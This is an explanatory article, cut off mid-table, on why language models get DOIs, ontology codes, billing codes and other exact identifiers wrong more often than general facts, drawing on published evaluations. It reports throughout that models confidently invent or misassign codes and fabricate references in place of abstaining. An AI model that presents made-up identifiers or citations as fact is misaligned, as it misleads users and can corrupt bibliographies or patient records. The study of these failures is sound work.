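# Why Language Models Get Exact Numbers and Codes Wrong More Often than General Facts

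## What counts as an exact identifier, and how a model writes one

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models, and people use them to look up facts on most subjects, including medicine, law and science. The models are good at general facts but noticeably worse at exact numbers and codes. A model that can correctly explain what a research paper argues will often give the wrong catalogue number for it, in the right format and with no sign of doubt. *MuninAI* (2026), a paper on an AI research assistant, cites an evaluation by Rao and Callison-Burch which found that this number is consistently the worst field in references that models write.

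### One paper, four facts

*From memorization to generalization* (Pericharla, Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi, 2026) is a paper about training language models to match biomedical terms with their database codes. A user might ask a model for the paper's topic, first author, year or DOI (digital object identifier, the code publishers attach to a paper so that links to it keep working).

The paper's topic is a gist-level fact, which one can state correctly in many wordings or at a coarse level. "It's about teaching models gene codes" would do, and so would "something on medical vocabularies". The author has only one correct surname, but a reader given "Pericarla" will still find the right person. A year that is off by one is wrong but still tells the reader roughly when the paper came out. Changing any digit of the DOI, 10.3389/fdgth.2026.1783907, gives a link that goes nowhere or to another paper. An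 exact identifier is a number or code like this DOI, useful only if every character is right.

Some parts of that DOI are easier to write than others, though. DataCite's *DOI Basics* explains that all DOIs begin with "10." and a number that has no meaning of its own. The publisher chooses what follows the slash. Here it is "fdgth", for the journal *Frontiers in Digital Health*, followed by the year and seven more digits. An earlier article in the same journal has the DOI 10.3389/fdgth.2025.1495040. Anyone who has seen that DOI can write the new one up to the last full stop, but they need to have seen the new one itself to know its final seven digits.

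Publishers are not really supposed to put meaningful information in a DOI. The international standard, ISO's *Information and documentation* (2025), describes a DOI as a string with no discernible meaning on its own. *Constructing your DOIs*, from Crossref, which registers DOIs for scholarly publishers, advises them to leave out journal initials, page numbers and dates. One reason is that nobody can correct a DOI later if the information in it turns out to be wrong. The other is that a visible pattern can lead software to predict DOIs that nobody has registered, a concern that applies rather well to language models.

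### Labels, patterned codes and quantities

An arbitrary identifier is a code that contains no clue to the thing it names. For example, the Human Phenotype Ontology (HPO), a standard vocabulary for the signs of disease, gives tremor the code HP:0001337. Action tremor sits directly beneath tremor in the HPO, but its code, listed in Helmholtz Munich's *Action tremor* entry, is HP:0002345, so knowing one code doesn't help you work out the other.

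An arbitrary identifier with one wrong digit is worthless, because it may refer to something unrelated. *Do LLMs Dream of Ontologies?* (Bombieri, Fiorini and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from the Gene Ontology (GO), a vocabulary for what genes do. GO:0060219 is a step in the development of light-sensing cells in the eye, while GO:0060519, one digit away, concerns cell adhesion in the growing prostate. Database designers deliberately choose identifiers that carry no meaning. *Identifiers for the 21st century*, a guide for life-science databases, recommends this because a code with meaning built into it can go out of date as scientific understanding changes.

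Genes have both arbitrary identifiers and lexicalized symbols, which are short codes that resemble or evoke the gene's name. For example, the gene for tumor protein p53 has the arbitrary identifier HGNC:11998 and the symbol TP53, which abbreviates the name. A reader who has never seen a lexicalized symbol paired with its name has a fair chance of guessing it.

Other codes are only partly arbitrary. ICD-10, the World Health Organization's classification of diseases, uses a letter followed by digits, and WHO's instruction manual, *ICD 10 2nd ed volume2*, ties each letter to a chapter (D and H each serve two). "Tremor, unspecified" is R25.1, which starts with R because that letter covers symptoms and signs in the WHO (2016) chapter list. Essential tremor (G25.0) and intention tremor (G25.2), both listed in the exclusion notes of CISMeF's *Tremor, unspecified*, start with G because that letter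 covers diseases of the nervous system. The final digit often follows a pattern too. BfArM, the agency that publishes the classification in Germany, notes that a final 8 usually means "other specified" and a final 9 "unspecified". But "Tremor, unspecified" ends in 1, so a writer who relied on the pattern would get it wrong.

Bombieri and colleagues count ICD-10 among the systems whose codes nobody can derive from the label alone. This is true of the whole code, but the first letter can sometimes be derived. Similarly, many court case numbers contain the year of filing, which a model may well have learned from other text, followed by a serial number, which it must have seen. These predictable parts also make a wrong code look convincing.

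Doses and dates differ from both because they lie on a scale, so the size of an error means something. The numerical difference between HP:0001338 and the code for tremor, by contrast, doesn't measure how wrong an answer is. If a treaty dates from 1648 and the model answers 1650, the answer is wrong but still useful to someone who only needs the century. An answer of 450 mg for a 500 mg dose gives a fair idea of how much of the drug people take, but it is no basis for a prescription. One misplaced decimal point makes a tenfold error, so in use a dose has to be as exact as a DOI.

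### Invented, misassigned or left blank

A wrong code can be invented, meaning it is well formed but belongs to nothing, or misassigned, meaning it is a real code that belongs to a different item. Ansari (2026), in *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review*, calls misassignment in references "identifier hijacking" and describes a reference whose link opens a real preprint with a different title and different authors. Misassignment is the worse error because a reader who clicks on an invented code gets an error message, while a reader who clicks on a misassigned one sees a real paper and may stop checking.

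A random slip is more likely to produce a real but wrong code, rather than a nonexistent one, when more of the possible codes are in use. GO codes have seven digits, which allows ten million combinations, and Pericharla and colleagues put the number of concepts at 43,303, so a random seven-digit number belongs to a concept about once in 230 tries. Short ICD-10 codes have one of 25 letters and two or three digits, which allows 27,500 combinations. Bombieri and colleagues count 11,494 in use, so a random one would be real about two times in five. Models do not pick codes at random, so these are only background rates. Given these rates, though, a high share of misassigned codes in ICD-10 and a low share in GO would be unsurprising and would be little evidence about the model.

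A reference to a real paper can carry a broken DOI, so a dead link doesn't prove that the reference was invented. *MagTrace* (2026), a paper on tracing magnetism research through the literature, therefore checks separately whether an identifier resolves and whether the cited paper exists. Sometimes a language model isn't the cause of the error. *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (2026) describes DOIs that software cut short while extracting text from a PDF.

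When a model lacks the true code or cannot retrieve it, it may confabulate, giving a specific, plausible and false answer, or abstain, leaving the field empty or stating that the code is unavailable. *Do Deployment Constraints Make LLMs Hallucinate Citations?* (2026) describes both in model-written references, some with the DOI missing or replaced by "n/a" and some with a DOI that looks fine but does not exist. Ansari's collection includes a case in between, a preprint number with the year and month filled in, followed by a row of X's. Plain accuracy scores count a blank and a false code as the same failure, even though a blank leaves the user with a quick search to do, while a false code can end up in a published bibliography or a patient's file.

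### From probabilities to digits

Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, define a language model as a system that takes the words so far and assigns a probability to each possible next word. In their example, after "So long and thanks for", the model gives "all" a probability of 0.44 and "the" 0.33. The program picks one word, adds it to the text, and computes new probabilities for the next word. It can always pick the most likely word or draw one at random in proportion to the probabilities, which is called sampling. The units are actually tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A long code takes several tokens, and where it is split may affect the errors.

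A model writes a DOI the same way it writes a sentence, one token at a time. After "The DOI is", the opening "10." is close to certain, and the journal's abbreviation and the year may be fairly predictable too. If training left no usable trace of the last seven digits, the probability spreads over many groups of digits, with none far ahead, and the program still picks one. Without a search tool, it doesn't check a DOI registry. The model can also write "I don't have the DOI", but only if it gives those words enough probability compared with a string of digits.

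The probabilities come from the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta model from 2024, has 405 billion of them. Most of the training is pretraining, in which the model predicts the next token across an enormous body of text (more than 15 trillion tokens for that Llama model) and an algorithm adjusts the parameters to improve the predictions. Most of what the model learns about DOIs or diseases is a by-product of this process. Developers then post-train the model on examples of instructions and good responses, people's preferences between answers, and problems that need step-by-step reasoning. Post-training makes the model work as an assistant and strongly affects whether it answers or declines.

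The network inside nearly all current models is a transformer, a stack of layers with the same design. For each token in the text the network keeps a long list of numbers, a vector, and every layer updates it in two steps. The attention part reads the vectors at the current position and at all earlier ones, and brings over whatever it has learned to treat as relevant. The feed-forward part then works on one position at a time. Neither part overwrites the vector. Each adds its output to what is already there, and *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) writes the update as

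*new vector = old vector + attention output + feed-forward output*

This running sum is called the residual stream. After the last layer, one more matrix converts the vector at the final position into a probability for every token in the vocabulary.

*Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) notes that the parts of the network communicate across layers and positions only through the residual stream. In the text "The HPO identifier for tremor is HP:", the model has to predict the first digits at the colon, a few tokens after "tremor". Attention has to carry any information the parameters hold about tremor to the colon, precisely enough to favour one number over thousands of similar ones. A general fact, such as that tremor is a kind of shaking, can still be recovered from a much less precise signal.

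All of this describes a model working from its parameters alone. *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack Into the Parameters* (2020) named this closed-book question answering, by analogy with an exam. Closed-book tests give evidence of what the network has stored and can retrieve. In the open-book version, the model also gets a passage containing the answer, as in the tests in *NanoKnow* (2026), or it runs a search and reads the results. With the right record in front of it, a model only has to copy the DOI, which is much easier than producing it from memory. A chatbot with a search tool can therefore avoid most of these errors if it searches and finds the right record.

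### Why a fair comparison is difficult

A test that asked a model for the topics and DOIs of a hundred papers would certainly find more errors in the DOIs, but some of that difference would come from the way the test works.

The obvious problem is that codes and topics are hard to score by the same standard. Pericharla and colleagues count a code as correct only if the model's top answer matches the true one exactly, which is the only reasonable rule for a code. A grader will be more lenient with topics and give "kidney formation" full credit for *kidney development*, while a code one digit away from GO:0001822 gets none. Asking for the exact title instead of the topic would make the scoring more even, but the question would no longer test gist.

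Guessing also helps much more with gist than with exact identifiers. A paper about chatbots almost certainly dates from the last few years, so a model with no memory of the paper could guess among five years and be right a fifth of the time. The HPO has about 18,800 terms, so even with the full list of valid codes, a guess would be right only once in 18,800 tries. Picking one year out of five takes 2.3 bits of information (the base-2 logarithm of 5), picking one HPO code takes about 14, and picking the last seven digits of the sample DOI takes about 23 if all combinations are equally likely. A model that scored the same on years and codes would therefore have shown far more memory for the codes.

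An important difficulty with codes is how rarely they appear in print. A fact's popularity is how often it appears in text that a model may have trained on, and for a code that usually means the name and the code together. Pericharla and colleagues counted names and codes separately in PubMed Central, an archive of full-text biomedical papers. In their sample of about 600 GO terms, the name had an average count of 68,371 and the code 8.9. For 600 genes, the averages were 19,072 for the full name, 9,309 for the symbol and 1.0 for the HGNC number. The counts for names are probably too high, since a word like "nucleus" appears in many papers that have nothing to do with the GO concept, but only an enormous correction would close the gap. Between 40 and 50 percent of HPO and GO codes never appear in the biomedical literature as annotations.

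A model could therefore be equally good at all facts it had met equally often and still look very bad at codes. Comparing two codes for the same gene, such as TP53 and HGNC:11998, removes part of this problem because exact matching is equally strict for both. But the symbol, TP53, resembles the gene's name and is also thousands of times more common in print, so we can't tell from a higher score for symbols alone which of those advantages produced it.

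## Codes compared with names for the same things

Pericharla and colleagues ran the gene comparison on two sizes of Llama 3.1 (8 and 70 billion parameters) and on OpenAI's GPT-4o. Their paper came out in April 2026, but all three models date from 2024. The questions were closed-book and direct, such as "What is the HPO identifier for the HPO term ataxia?" The models always output the most likely next token, so chance played no part in the answers.

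### One gene, a symbol and a number

For each vocabulary, Pericharla and colleagues ranked the codes by how often they appear in PubMed Central, divided the ranking into 20 equal groups and drew 30 codes from each group, for a total of 600. This keeps a few famous codes from dominating the score, but some vocabularies are still more common than others, as the second column of the table shows.

| What the model had to supply | Average mentions of the code | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.1 70B | GPT-4o |
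|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gene symbol (such as TP53) | 9,309 | 79.5% | 95.0% | 98.7% |
| GO code | 8.9 | 1.0% | 13.5% | 33.3% |
| HPO code | 1.0 | 0.5% | 5.0% | 8.8% |
| HGNC number (such as HGNC:11998) | 1.0 | 0.0% | 2.0% | 8.5% |

GPT-4o gave the right symbol for 98.7% of genes but the right number for only 8.5%, although the prompts contained the same kind of gene name in both cases. It nearly always wrote the correct symbol, so its failures with the numbers can't come from not recognising the genes.

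Finding the name from the code was even harder. GPT-4o correctly named 17.0% of GO codes and none of the HPO codes. Pericharla and colleagues connect this difference between the two directions to the "reversal curse", where a model trained on "A is B" often fails to get from B to A.

Accuracy in the table closely follows the number of mentions. HPO codes and HGNC numbers both average one mention, and GPT-4o scored almost the same on them. GO codes are about nine times as common, and GPT-4o got about four times as many right. All three are arbitrary, so arbitrariness can't explain the difference between them, and popularity is the obvious candidate. Symbols are a thousand times more common still, so the gap between the two gene rows reflects both rarity and arbitrariness.

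The mention counts are only a rough guide to what was in a model's training data. GPT-4o got about one HGNC number in twelve right, although these numbers hardly ever appear in papers, so it was presumably trained on other sources that contain them, such as database pages.

### What fine-tuning can and cannot separate

Pericharla and colleagues also fine-tuned the smallest model, training the finished model further on a small set of examples. They wrote each of 600 name-and-code pairs as five differently worded questions and went through the set 20 times, so they trained the model on every pair 100 times. They kept back another 600 pairs per vocabulary, matched for popularity, to test whether the training helped with codes it had not included.

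| | Trained pairs, before → after | Withheld pairs, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Gene symbol | 79.5% → 98.8% | 83.5% → 87.4% |
| GO code | 1.0% → 43.7% | 1.6% → 1.5% |
| HPO code | 0.5% → 21.2% | 0.2% → 0.4% |
| HGNC number | 0.0% → 1.2% | 0.0% → 0.5% |

Training on 600 pairs gave essentially no improvement on the other 600 for the three arbitrary codes and a small improvement for symbols. Pericharla and colleagues conclude that models can generalize from lexicalized symbols but can only memorize arbitrary identifiers.

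The second half of that claim is hard to dispute, but the evidence for the first half is weaker than it looks. The model already gave 83.5% of the withheld symbols correctly before any fine-tuning, so those genes can't show what it learned. After fine-tuning, 8.2% of all withheld genes went from wrong to right, about half of the 16.5% it had missed, and 4.3% went from right to wrong, for a net gain of 3.9 points.

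The gains on withheld genes have two possible explanations. The model may have learned how gene names are usually abbreviated and used that to work out symbols it had never seen. Or the symbols may have appeared in its pretraining data, and fine-tuning only taught it to answer with the official symbol rather than an older alias or a sentence of explanation. The second explanation could apply to nearly every withheld gene's symbol, since symbols average thousands of mentions, but to hardly any HGNC number.

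The gain in the other direction is larger but has the same weakness. When Pericharla and colleagues trained the model to expand symbols into full gene names, its score on genes withheld from training rose from 48.9% to 69.9%. The model may have inferred the names from the letters in the symbols, or the training may have given it practice in the exact wording of official gene names.

A cleaner test would use genes whose symbols are as rare as GO codes, or invented genes with new names and symbols. A model that still supplied the right symbol would have to be working it out from the name. The published results don't report rare or invented symbols separately. Even the seven trained symbols that the model still got wrong after fine-tuning averaged 1,069 mentions, over a hundred times the GO average.

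Although each training pair appeared 100 times during fine-tuning, the model learned 43.7% of the GO codes, 21.2% of the HPO codes and 1.2% of the HGNC numbers. The arbitrariness of the codes can't explain these differences. Pericharla and colleagues attribute them to earlier exposure. The GO codes that the model learned averaged 15.0 mentions in PubMed Central, against 3.1 for those it failed to learn, and for HPO the averages were 2.5 and 0.6. On this view, fine-tuning mostly strengthens associations that the model had already begun to learn in pretraining.

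HPO codes and HGNC numbers are hard to fit to this explanation because both average 1.0 mentions. But the HGNC counts have a standard deviation of 14.3, which means a few often-mentioned numbers account for nearly all the mentions and most numbers have none. The typical HPO code may well have been mentioned more often than the typical HGNC number.

A small model can evidently store an entire vocabulary of arbitrary codes, so none of these figures is an upper limit. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-tuning Large Language Models for Rare Disease Concept Normalization*, trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 on all 17,066 HPO terms for 100 passes, and the model got over 99% of the codes right. If each term made one training sentence, that comes to about 13,000 parameter updates, compared with 1,875 for Pericharla and colleagues. The difference in accuracy is therefore probably due to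 training settings.

The Llama 2 model's knowledge of the codes was oddly narrow, however. Its accuracy fell to 11.2% when Wang and colleagues replaced the official terms with synonyms from the same vocabulary, and to 10.2% when they changed a single letter. A person who had memorized the code for "hearing impairment" would give the same code for "hearing loss". The model had to be trained on synonyms too, and when its training included half of them, it gave the correct code for 92.7% of the rest.

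### The embedding test

Pericharla and colleagues looked for a reason inside the model why symbols might be easier. Texts that the model treats as related tend to have vectors pointing in similar directions. Cosine similarity measures this: it is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. They fed the names and codes separately into an 8-billion-parameter Llama base model, averaged the last layer's vectors over the tokens of each, and computed for every pair

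*Δ = similarity of the name to its own code − average similarity of non-matching pairs*

If the model's vector for "tremor" were no closer to HP:0001337 than to any other HPO code, Δ would be about zero. Δ was about zero for HPO codes, GO codes and HGNC numbers, with no statistically detectable difference between the three. It was clearly higher for gene names and their symbols.

This fits the idea that symbols, unlike numbers, carry meaning for the model. But Pericharla and colleagues call the differences in similarity "modest" and treat lexicalization as a contributing factor, not the dominant one. The test also can't rule out popularity as an explanation. The vectors for "tumor protein p53" and "TP53" could be similar because the two share characters, or because they appeared side by side thousands of times in the training data. An arbitrary code that appeared as often as TP53 might also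 have a vector similar to its name's.

### How far popularity goes

Testing whether arbitrariness is itself a barrier requires arbitrary codes that are common. Bombieri and colleagues tested enough codes to include some. In a study first released in 2024 and revised in 2025, they asked four models for the code of every concept in GO and in Uberon, a vocabulary of animal anatomy. They also tested 11,494 short ICD-10 codes and 30,000 entries from Wikidata, a general-purpose public database.

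| | Pythia-12B | Gemini 1.5 Flash | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICD-10 | 0.6% | 6.5% | 24.9% | 37.5% |
| GO | 0.7% | 1.4% | 6.1% | 12.7% |
| Uberon | 0.0% | 0.03% | 0.4% | 1.3% |
| Wikidata | 0.0% | 0.01% | 0.3% | 0.7% |

GPT-4's 12.7% on GO is well below the 33.3% that Pericharla and colleagues report for GPT-4o. The samples differ as well as the models. Bombieri and colleagues included every obscure concept in GO, while Pericharla and colleagues aimed to exclude unused codes.

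Bombieri and colleagues then searched Google for each name together with its code and sorted the concepts into 50 buckets by number of hits. Average accuracy rose almost continuously from the rarest bucket to the most common. The rank correlation between hits and accuracy, which is 1 when the two orderings agree perfectly, was 0.98 for GPT-4 on GO and 0.92 on ICD-10.

These correlations compare 50 averages, which hide the scatter among individual codes. A correlation of 0.98 means that the average rises steadily with popularity, not that hit counts almost perfectly predict whether GPT-4 knows a given code. Google's hit counts are also a proxy for how often codes appear in training data, which OpenAI and Google have not published. Pythia, an open model from the research group EleutherAI, allows a more direct check because its developers documented its training set. That set included PubMed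 text, in which 15,494 of the 15,543 Uberon codes never occur, and Pythia got no Uberon codes right.

GPT-4 answered every question correctly in some of the most popular GO buckets and scored above 80% in some of the most popular ICD-10 buckets. GO codes are as arbitrary as HGNC numbers, so a model can evidently recall an arbitrary code if the code appears often enough in its training data.

Popularity also makes a large difference within medical billing codes. In *Large Language Models Are Poor Medical Coders*, Soroush, Glicksberg and colleagues (2024) gave models the official description of every code that the Mount Sinai hospitals in New York had used over 12 months and asked for the code. The codes came from two American versions of the disease classification (the older ICD-9-CM and the current ICD-10-CM) and from CPT, the American list of medical procedures. GPT-4 got 45.9% of the ICD-9-CM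 codes, 33.9% of the ICD-10-CM codes and 49.8% of the CPT codes exactly right.

The researchers drew a second sample of 200 codes per system, in which codes the hospitals had used more often were more likely to be drawn. GPT-4 scored 78.5%, 75.5% and 83.5% on this sample, so a user who asks mostly about common conditions would see much higher accuracy than the headline figures. The test was easier than real work in one respect, because it supplied the official description of each code. Mount Sinai cautioned in its press release that performance could be worse in practice.

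Other studies support this. *Mapping Biomedical Ontology Terms to IDs* (2024) began with the hypothesis that GPT-4 would do better on codes that appear more often in the literature. In *Predicting Failures of LLMs to Link Biomedical Ontology Terms to Identifiers*, Hier, Platt and Obafemi-Ajayi (2025) tested several possible predictors on GPT-4o and the largest Llama 3.1, and exposure to the code was the strongest. The models almost always failed on terms that were unused in practice. Unexpectedly, leading zeros in an HPO code also predicted success. This may reflect the popularity of the terms, if low numbers belong to older and more familiar ones.

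A model's accuracy on the same vocabulary can vary widely depending on who picks the terms. Zhong, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing the Accuracy of Human Phenotype Ontology Identification*, showed GPT-4o 27 photographs of patients with rare diseases and asked for the most obvious HPO terms with their codes. It produced 117 terms, and 50 of the codes (43%) were right, about five times the rate that Pericharla and colleagues found. GPT-4o chose which features to mention, and it would naturally favour common ones. The names were also more useful than the codes. Junior doctors who saw GPT-4o's terms and then searched the HPO website described 67.4% of the images correctly, compared with 20.4% for those who only searched.

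Rarity therefore probably accounts for most of the gap between 98.7% and 8.5%. If papers printed HGNC numbers as often as gene symbols, GPT-4o would likely get most of them right. Arbitrariness makes the effect of rarity worse, because a model can still try to build a rare symbol from the gene's name but has nothing to build a rare number from. This explanation is an inference from several studies, since nobody has yet compared symbols and numbers that are equally common.

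### What the models write instead

The wrong codes suggest what the model does when it lacks the right one. The next table shows GPT-4's accuracy and the share of its wrong answers that were invented.

| Codes | Study | Exactly right | Invented, as share of wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GO | Bombieri and colleagues | 12.7% | 7.6% |
| Uberon | Bombieri and colleagues | 1.3% | 15.9% |
| Wikidata | Bombieri and colleagues | 0.7% | 15.1% |
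| ICD-10 | Bombieri and colleagues | 37.5% | 30.2% |
| ICD-9-CM | Soroush and colleagues | 45.9% | 2.9% |
| ICD-10-CM | Soroush and colleagues | 33.9% | 18.5% |
| CPT | Soroush and colleagues | 49.8% | 6.1% |

If a model typed digits at random, nearly all of its wrong GO answers would be codes that don't exist, because only about one in 230 seven-digit numbers is a real GO code. For ICD-10, the share would be around 60%. GPT-4 showed the opposite pattern, with invented codes making up 7.6% of its wrong GO answers and 30.2% of its wrong ICD-10 answers. Real GO codes may cluster in certain ranges, which would make accidental matches more likely, but clustering is unlikely to explain why more than nine in ten of the wrong GO answers were real codes.

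More likely, GPT-4 was reproducing whole GO codes it had memorized and attaching them to the wrong names. Bombieri and colleagues compared the name in the question with the actual name for the wrong code, dividing the number of words the two names share by the number of distinct words across both. This overlap averaged 0.34 for GPT-4's wrong GO answers, against 0.15 for Pythia, which gave almost no correct codes. So GPT-4 often gave the code for a related concept, even though that code was typically about four edits away from the right one.

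With ICD-10, a model can remember part of a code and guess the rest. Soroush and colleagues found that 86.5% of GPT-4's wrong ICD-10-CM answers contained a run of at least three correct characters, and that errors mostly came after the third character. The first three characters give the general category of disease. A model that gets the category right and guesses the subdivision will sometimes write one that doesn't exist. ICD-10-CM codes have up to seven characters, while ICD-9-CM codes have up to five. The extra characters leave more room for this mistake, which may be why the rate of invented codes is so much higher in ICD-10-CM.

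Some models rarely invent codes because they repeat a small set of real ones. Gemini 1.5 Flash used 237 different codes to answer 15,543 questions about Uberon. Only 2% of its wrong answers were invented codes, but it got 0.03% of the questions right. GPT-3.5 repeated each wrong ICD-10-CM code 94 times on average, while GPT-4 repeated each of its wrong codes fewer than four times. Bombieri and colleagues found that the GO codes the weaker models repeated most tended to be popular ones, but this was not true of GPT-4. For billing codes, nearly every model's most common wrong procedure code was 84120, a urine test for porphyrins. Soroush and colleagues could find no reason for this.

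A low rate of invented codes therefore doesn't show that a model knows the codes. Groza, Caufield and colleagues (2024), in *An evaluation of GPT models for phenotype concept recognition*, had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 read medical abstracts and examination notes and return the HPO codes for any signs of disease. They found so few non-existent codes that they did not consider hallucination a problem for this task. But when GPT-4 had a plain instruction and no list of codes to copy from, well over half of the codes it returned for the abstracts disagreed with the experts' annotations.

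Some of those were misassigned. GPT-4, for example, consistently labelled "Angelman's syndrome" with the code for poor wound healing, and GPT-3.5 labelled it with the code for decreased body weight. HPO lists signs, not diseases, so it had no code for the syndrome, but the models supplied a real code anyway. Invented codes were rare partly because the models coded what they noticed in the text and could skip the rest, whereas Bombieri and colleagues required an answer for every concept.

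Studies also count different things. Zhong and colleagues report that GPT-4o "fabricated" 34.2% of its HPO terms, but they counted terms that a search of the HPO website could not find, not codes that don't exist, so their result need not contradict that of Groza and colleagues. Wang and colleagues give HP:0012824 as an example of an imaginary answer from GPT-3.5, but they note that the code is real and belongs to the HPO entry "Severity". GPT-3.5 had made up the name it gave for the code. Even for similar codes and the same family of model, the rate was 30.2% in Bombieri and colleagues' study and 18.5% in Soroush and colleagues', which used different versions of GPT-4 and different samples of codes.

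The edit distances that Bombieri and colleagues report for ICD-10 are also somewhat suspect. GPT-4's wrong answers were on average 5.4 edits from the true code, which is more than the number of characters in the codes they tested. Formatting or overlong answers must have added to the count, so the run of correct characters in the billing study is better evidence of how models get these codes wrong.

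### Right codes are steadier than wrong ones

Groza and colleagues ran GPT-4 five times on the same texts with the same instruction. Of the correct codes, 76% appeared in all five runs, compared with only 28% of the wrong ones. One would expect this difference if the model has stored the correct codes but produces the wrong ones by picking among roughly equally likely candidates.

Bombieri and colleagues turned the idea into a measure. They asked each question at 11 settings of temperature, which controls how much randomness goes into the choice of tokens, and computed

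*stability = 1 − (U − 1) / (M − 1)*

where M is the number of attempts and U is the number of different answers. Eleven identical answers score 1 and eleven different answers score 0. For GPT-3.5 on GO, the buckets with higher stability were also the more accurate ones, with a rank correlation of 0.95. Asking in five languages instead gave 0.85. Repeating the question at zero temperature was useless, because the model just gave the same answer again whether or not it was right. For the rarest GO codes, none of the varied attempts hit the right answer, so a user couldn't have recovered the code by asking repeatedly. These are again comparisons of bucket averages, and they don't show how reliably stability would flag a single wrong code.

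### Tests on models of 2026

As of early December 2026, there appears to be no published test that gives current flagship models the same genes and asks for both symbol and number. Some recent work does try to keep recalled identifiers from affecting its results. In *What Does an Ontology Catch?*, an October paper on AI agents that query databases, Orzechowski, Tawfiq and Kosciolek (2026) had Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 write a formal description of UniProt, a protein database, from a summary of its contents. Because a model may remember identifiers from public databases, they also had it work from a copy of the summary with the identifiers renamed. This precaution doesn't measure how many identifiers, if any, the model remembers.

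*When the Text Is Silent* (November 2026) reports that three models gave the right gender and age for more than 97% of the public figures they recognised, and correctly stated whether the person was alive in 95 to 97% of cases. These facts have few possible values, and a first name often reveals gender, so the scores include many easy guesses. Comparing them with scores for codes would be unfair in the same way as comparing topics with DOIs.

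Current models very likely know more codes than GPT-4o did. Accuracy rose with each step up in the first table, and GPT-4's accuracy on ICD-10-CM rose from 27.5% to 33.9% between its March and November 2023 versions. It is unknown how much of that improvement extends to the rare codes. If a code appears in only two papers, even a much larger model has very little to learn from, unless its developers train it on the database itself.

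## Citations, case numbers and doses: which part of a record goes wrong

Gene symbols and HGNC numbers differ so much in how often they appear in print that comparing them can't isolate the effect of exactness. References to research papers allow a somewhat fairer comparison, because a single reference contains words (the title), a coarse number (the year) and an exact identifier (the DOI). However, nearly everyone who cites a paper includes its authors and year, while many leave out the DOI, so a model has probably seen the DOI less often.

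### Error rates by field

Walters and Wilder (2023) made an early count of this kind in *Fabrication and errors in the bibliographic citations generated by ChatGPT*. They asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 for short literature reviews on 42 topics, from e-cigarettes to Stonehenge, and looked up all 636 references. They found that 55% of GPT-3.5's references and 18% of GPT-4's were fabricated. They then checked the details of the references to real works.

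Three recent studies ran similar tests on newer models. Linardon, Jarman and colleagues (2025), in *Influence of Topic Familiarity and Prompt Specificity on Citation Fabrication*, had GPT-4o write six reviews about mental disorders and found that 141 of the 176 references were real. Bernstein, Bol and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Citation Accuracy of ChatGPT-5*, asked ChatGPT-5 questions based on orthopaedic guidelines and checked 2,736 references, including the PMID, the number PubMed gives each article. The model could search the web but didn't have to. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents*, gave GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash the title and first author of 931 papers, switched on web search, and asked for a full entry for each in BibTeX, a standard reference format.

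| Share wrong | GPT-3.5 (2023) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-4o (2025) | ChatGPT-5 (2026) | Three models with search (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Author | 14% | 6% | 14.9% | 16.2% | 8.9% |
| Title | 6% | 3% | 15.6% | 30.7% | 19.4% |
| Year | 22% | 16% | 23.4% | 7.2% | 11.7% |
| Journal | 14% | 4% | 15.2% | 18.9% | 12.4% |
| Volume | 34% (any of volume, issue, pages) | 13% (any of volume, issue, pages) | 30.0% | 25.6% | 16.7% |
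| Issue | – | – | 27.9% | – | 28.0% |
| Pages | – | – | 29.8% | 27.5% | 22.5% |
| DOI or PMID | – | – | 37.8% | 37.3% | 24.5% |

The researchers counted differently, so the columns don't measure progress over time. Walters and Wilder left out invented references, as did Linardon and colleagues. Bernstein and colleagues calculated their rates over all references, including the 7% that ChatGPT-5 fabricated. Rao and Callison-Burch counted a blank field as an error. None of the four studies includes the flagship models of late 2026.

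Within each column, volume, issue and page numbers were mostly less accurate than names, and the DOI or PMID was the least or second least accurate field. *MuninAI* credits Rao and Callison-Burch with the claim that the DOI is consistently the worst field, but they were summarizing earlier studies. In their own test, the issue number was less accurate than the DOI.

Years and titles don't fit this pattern as well. GPT-4 got the year wrong more often than the volume, issue and page numbers put together. For older works, ChatGPT often gave the date someone posted the text online instead of the original date. ChatGPT-5, however, was better at years than at anything else. It got 198 years wrong and fabricated 195 references, so if the graders marked every field of a fabricated reference as wrong, it misdated only three real papers.

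The title was ChatGPT-5's second-worst field when Bernstein and colleagues counted any discrepancy with PubMed as an error. ChatGPT-5 often shortened titles or blended the titles of similar studies. This scoring treats a title as a long exact code, so the result is weak evidence against the idea that exact identifiers are harder to get right. In Rao and Callison-Burch's test, 13.9% of the titles were partly right, mostly with minor formatting differences, and accepting those raises title accuracy from 80.6% to 94.5%. A slightly wrong title will usually still lead a reader to the paper, unlike ChatGPT-5's wrong PMIDs, some of which were only a digit off while some belonged to other articles in the same journal or volume.

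### How much of the gap is blanks

Rao and Callison-Burch's prompt already contained the title and the first author, so the scores for those two fields mostly reflect copying. The year and the journal are better fields to compare with the DOI. The models failed to give the correct DOI about twice as often as they failed to give the correct year or journal.

In most of these failures, the models left the field blank. They omitted the DOI in 16.0% of cases and gave a wrong or partly right one in 8.5%. They omitted the issue number in 24.9% of cases and got it wrong in only about 3%. When they did give an issue number, it was right 96% of the time, compared with 90% for DOIs. Issue numbers therefore ranked last mainly because the models omitted them rather than made them up.

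Some of the wrong DOIs still led to the right work. A human checker examined a sample of 76 DOIs that did not match the record and found that 29 belonged to another version of the right paper, such as the preprint.

Rao and Callison-Burch also split the papers in their study into three groups: the most cited papers from 2010 to 2022, papers in the bottom quarter of their journal or conference by citation count, and papers from 2025 and 2026 that were mostly absent from the models' training data.

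| Share correct | Most cited | Rarely cited | Recent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year | 98.7% | 88.3% | 67.0% |
| Journal or conference | 97.4% | 88.0% | 67.0% |
| Volume | 89.8% | 82.5% | 57.2% |
| Issue | 74.1% | 71.5% | 59.3% |
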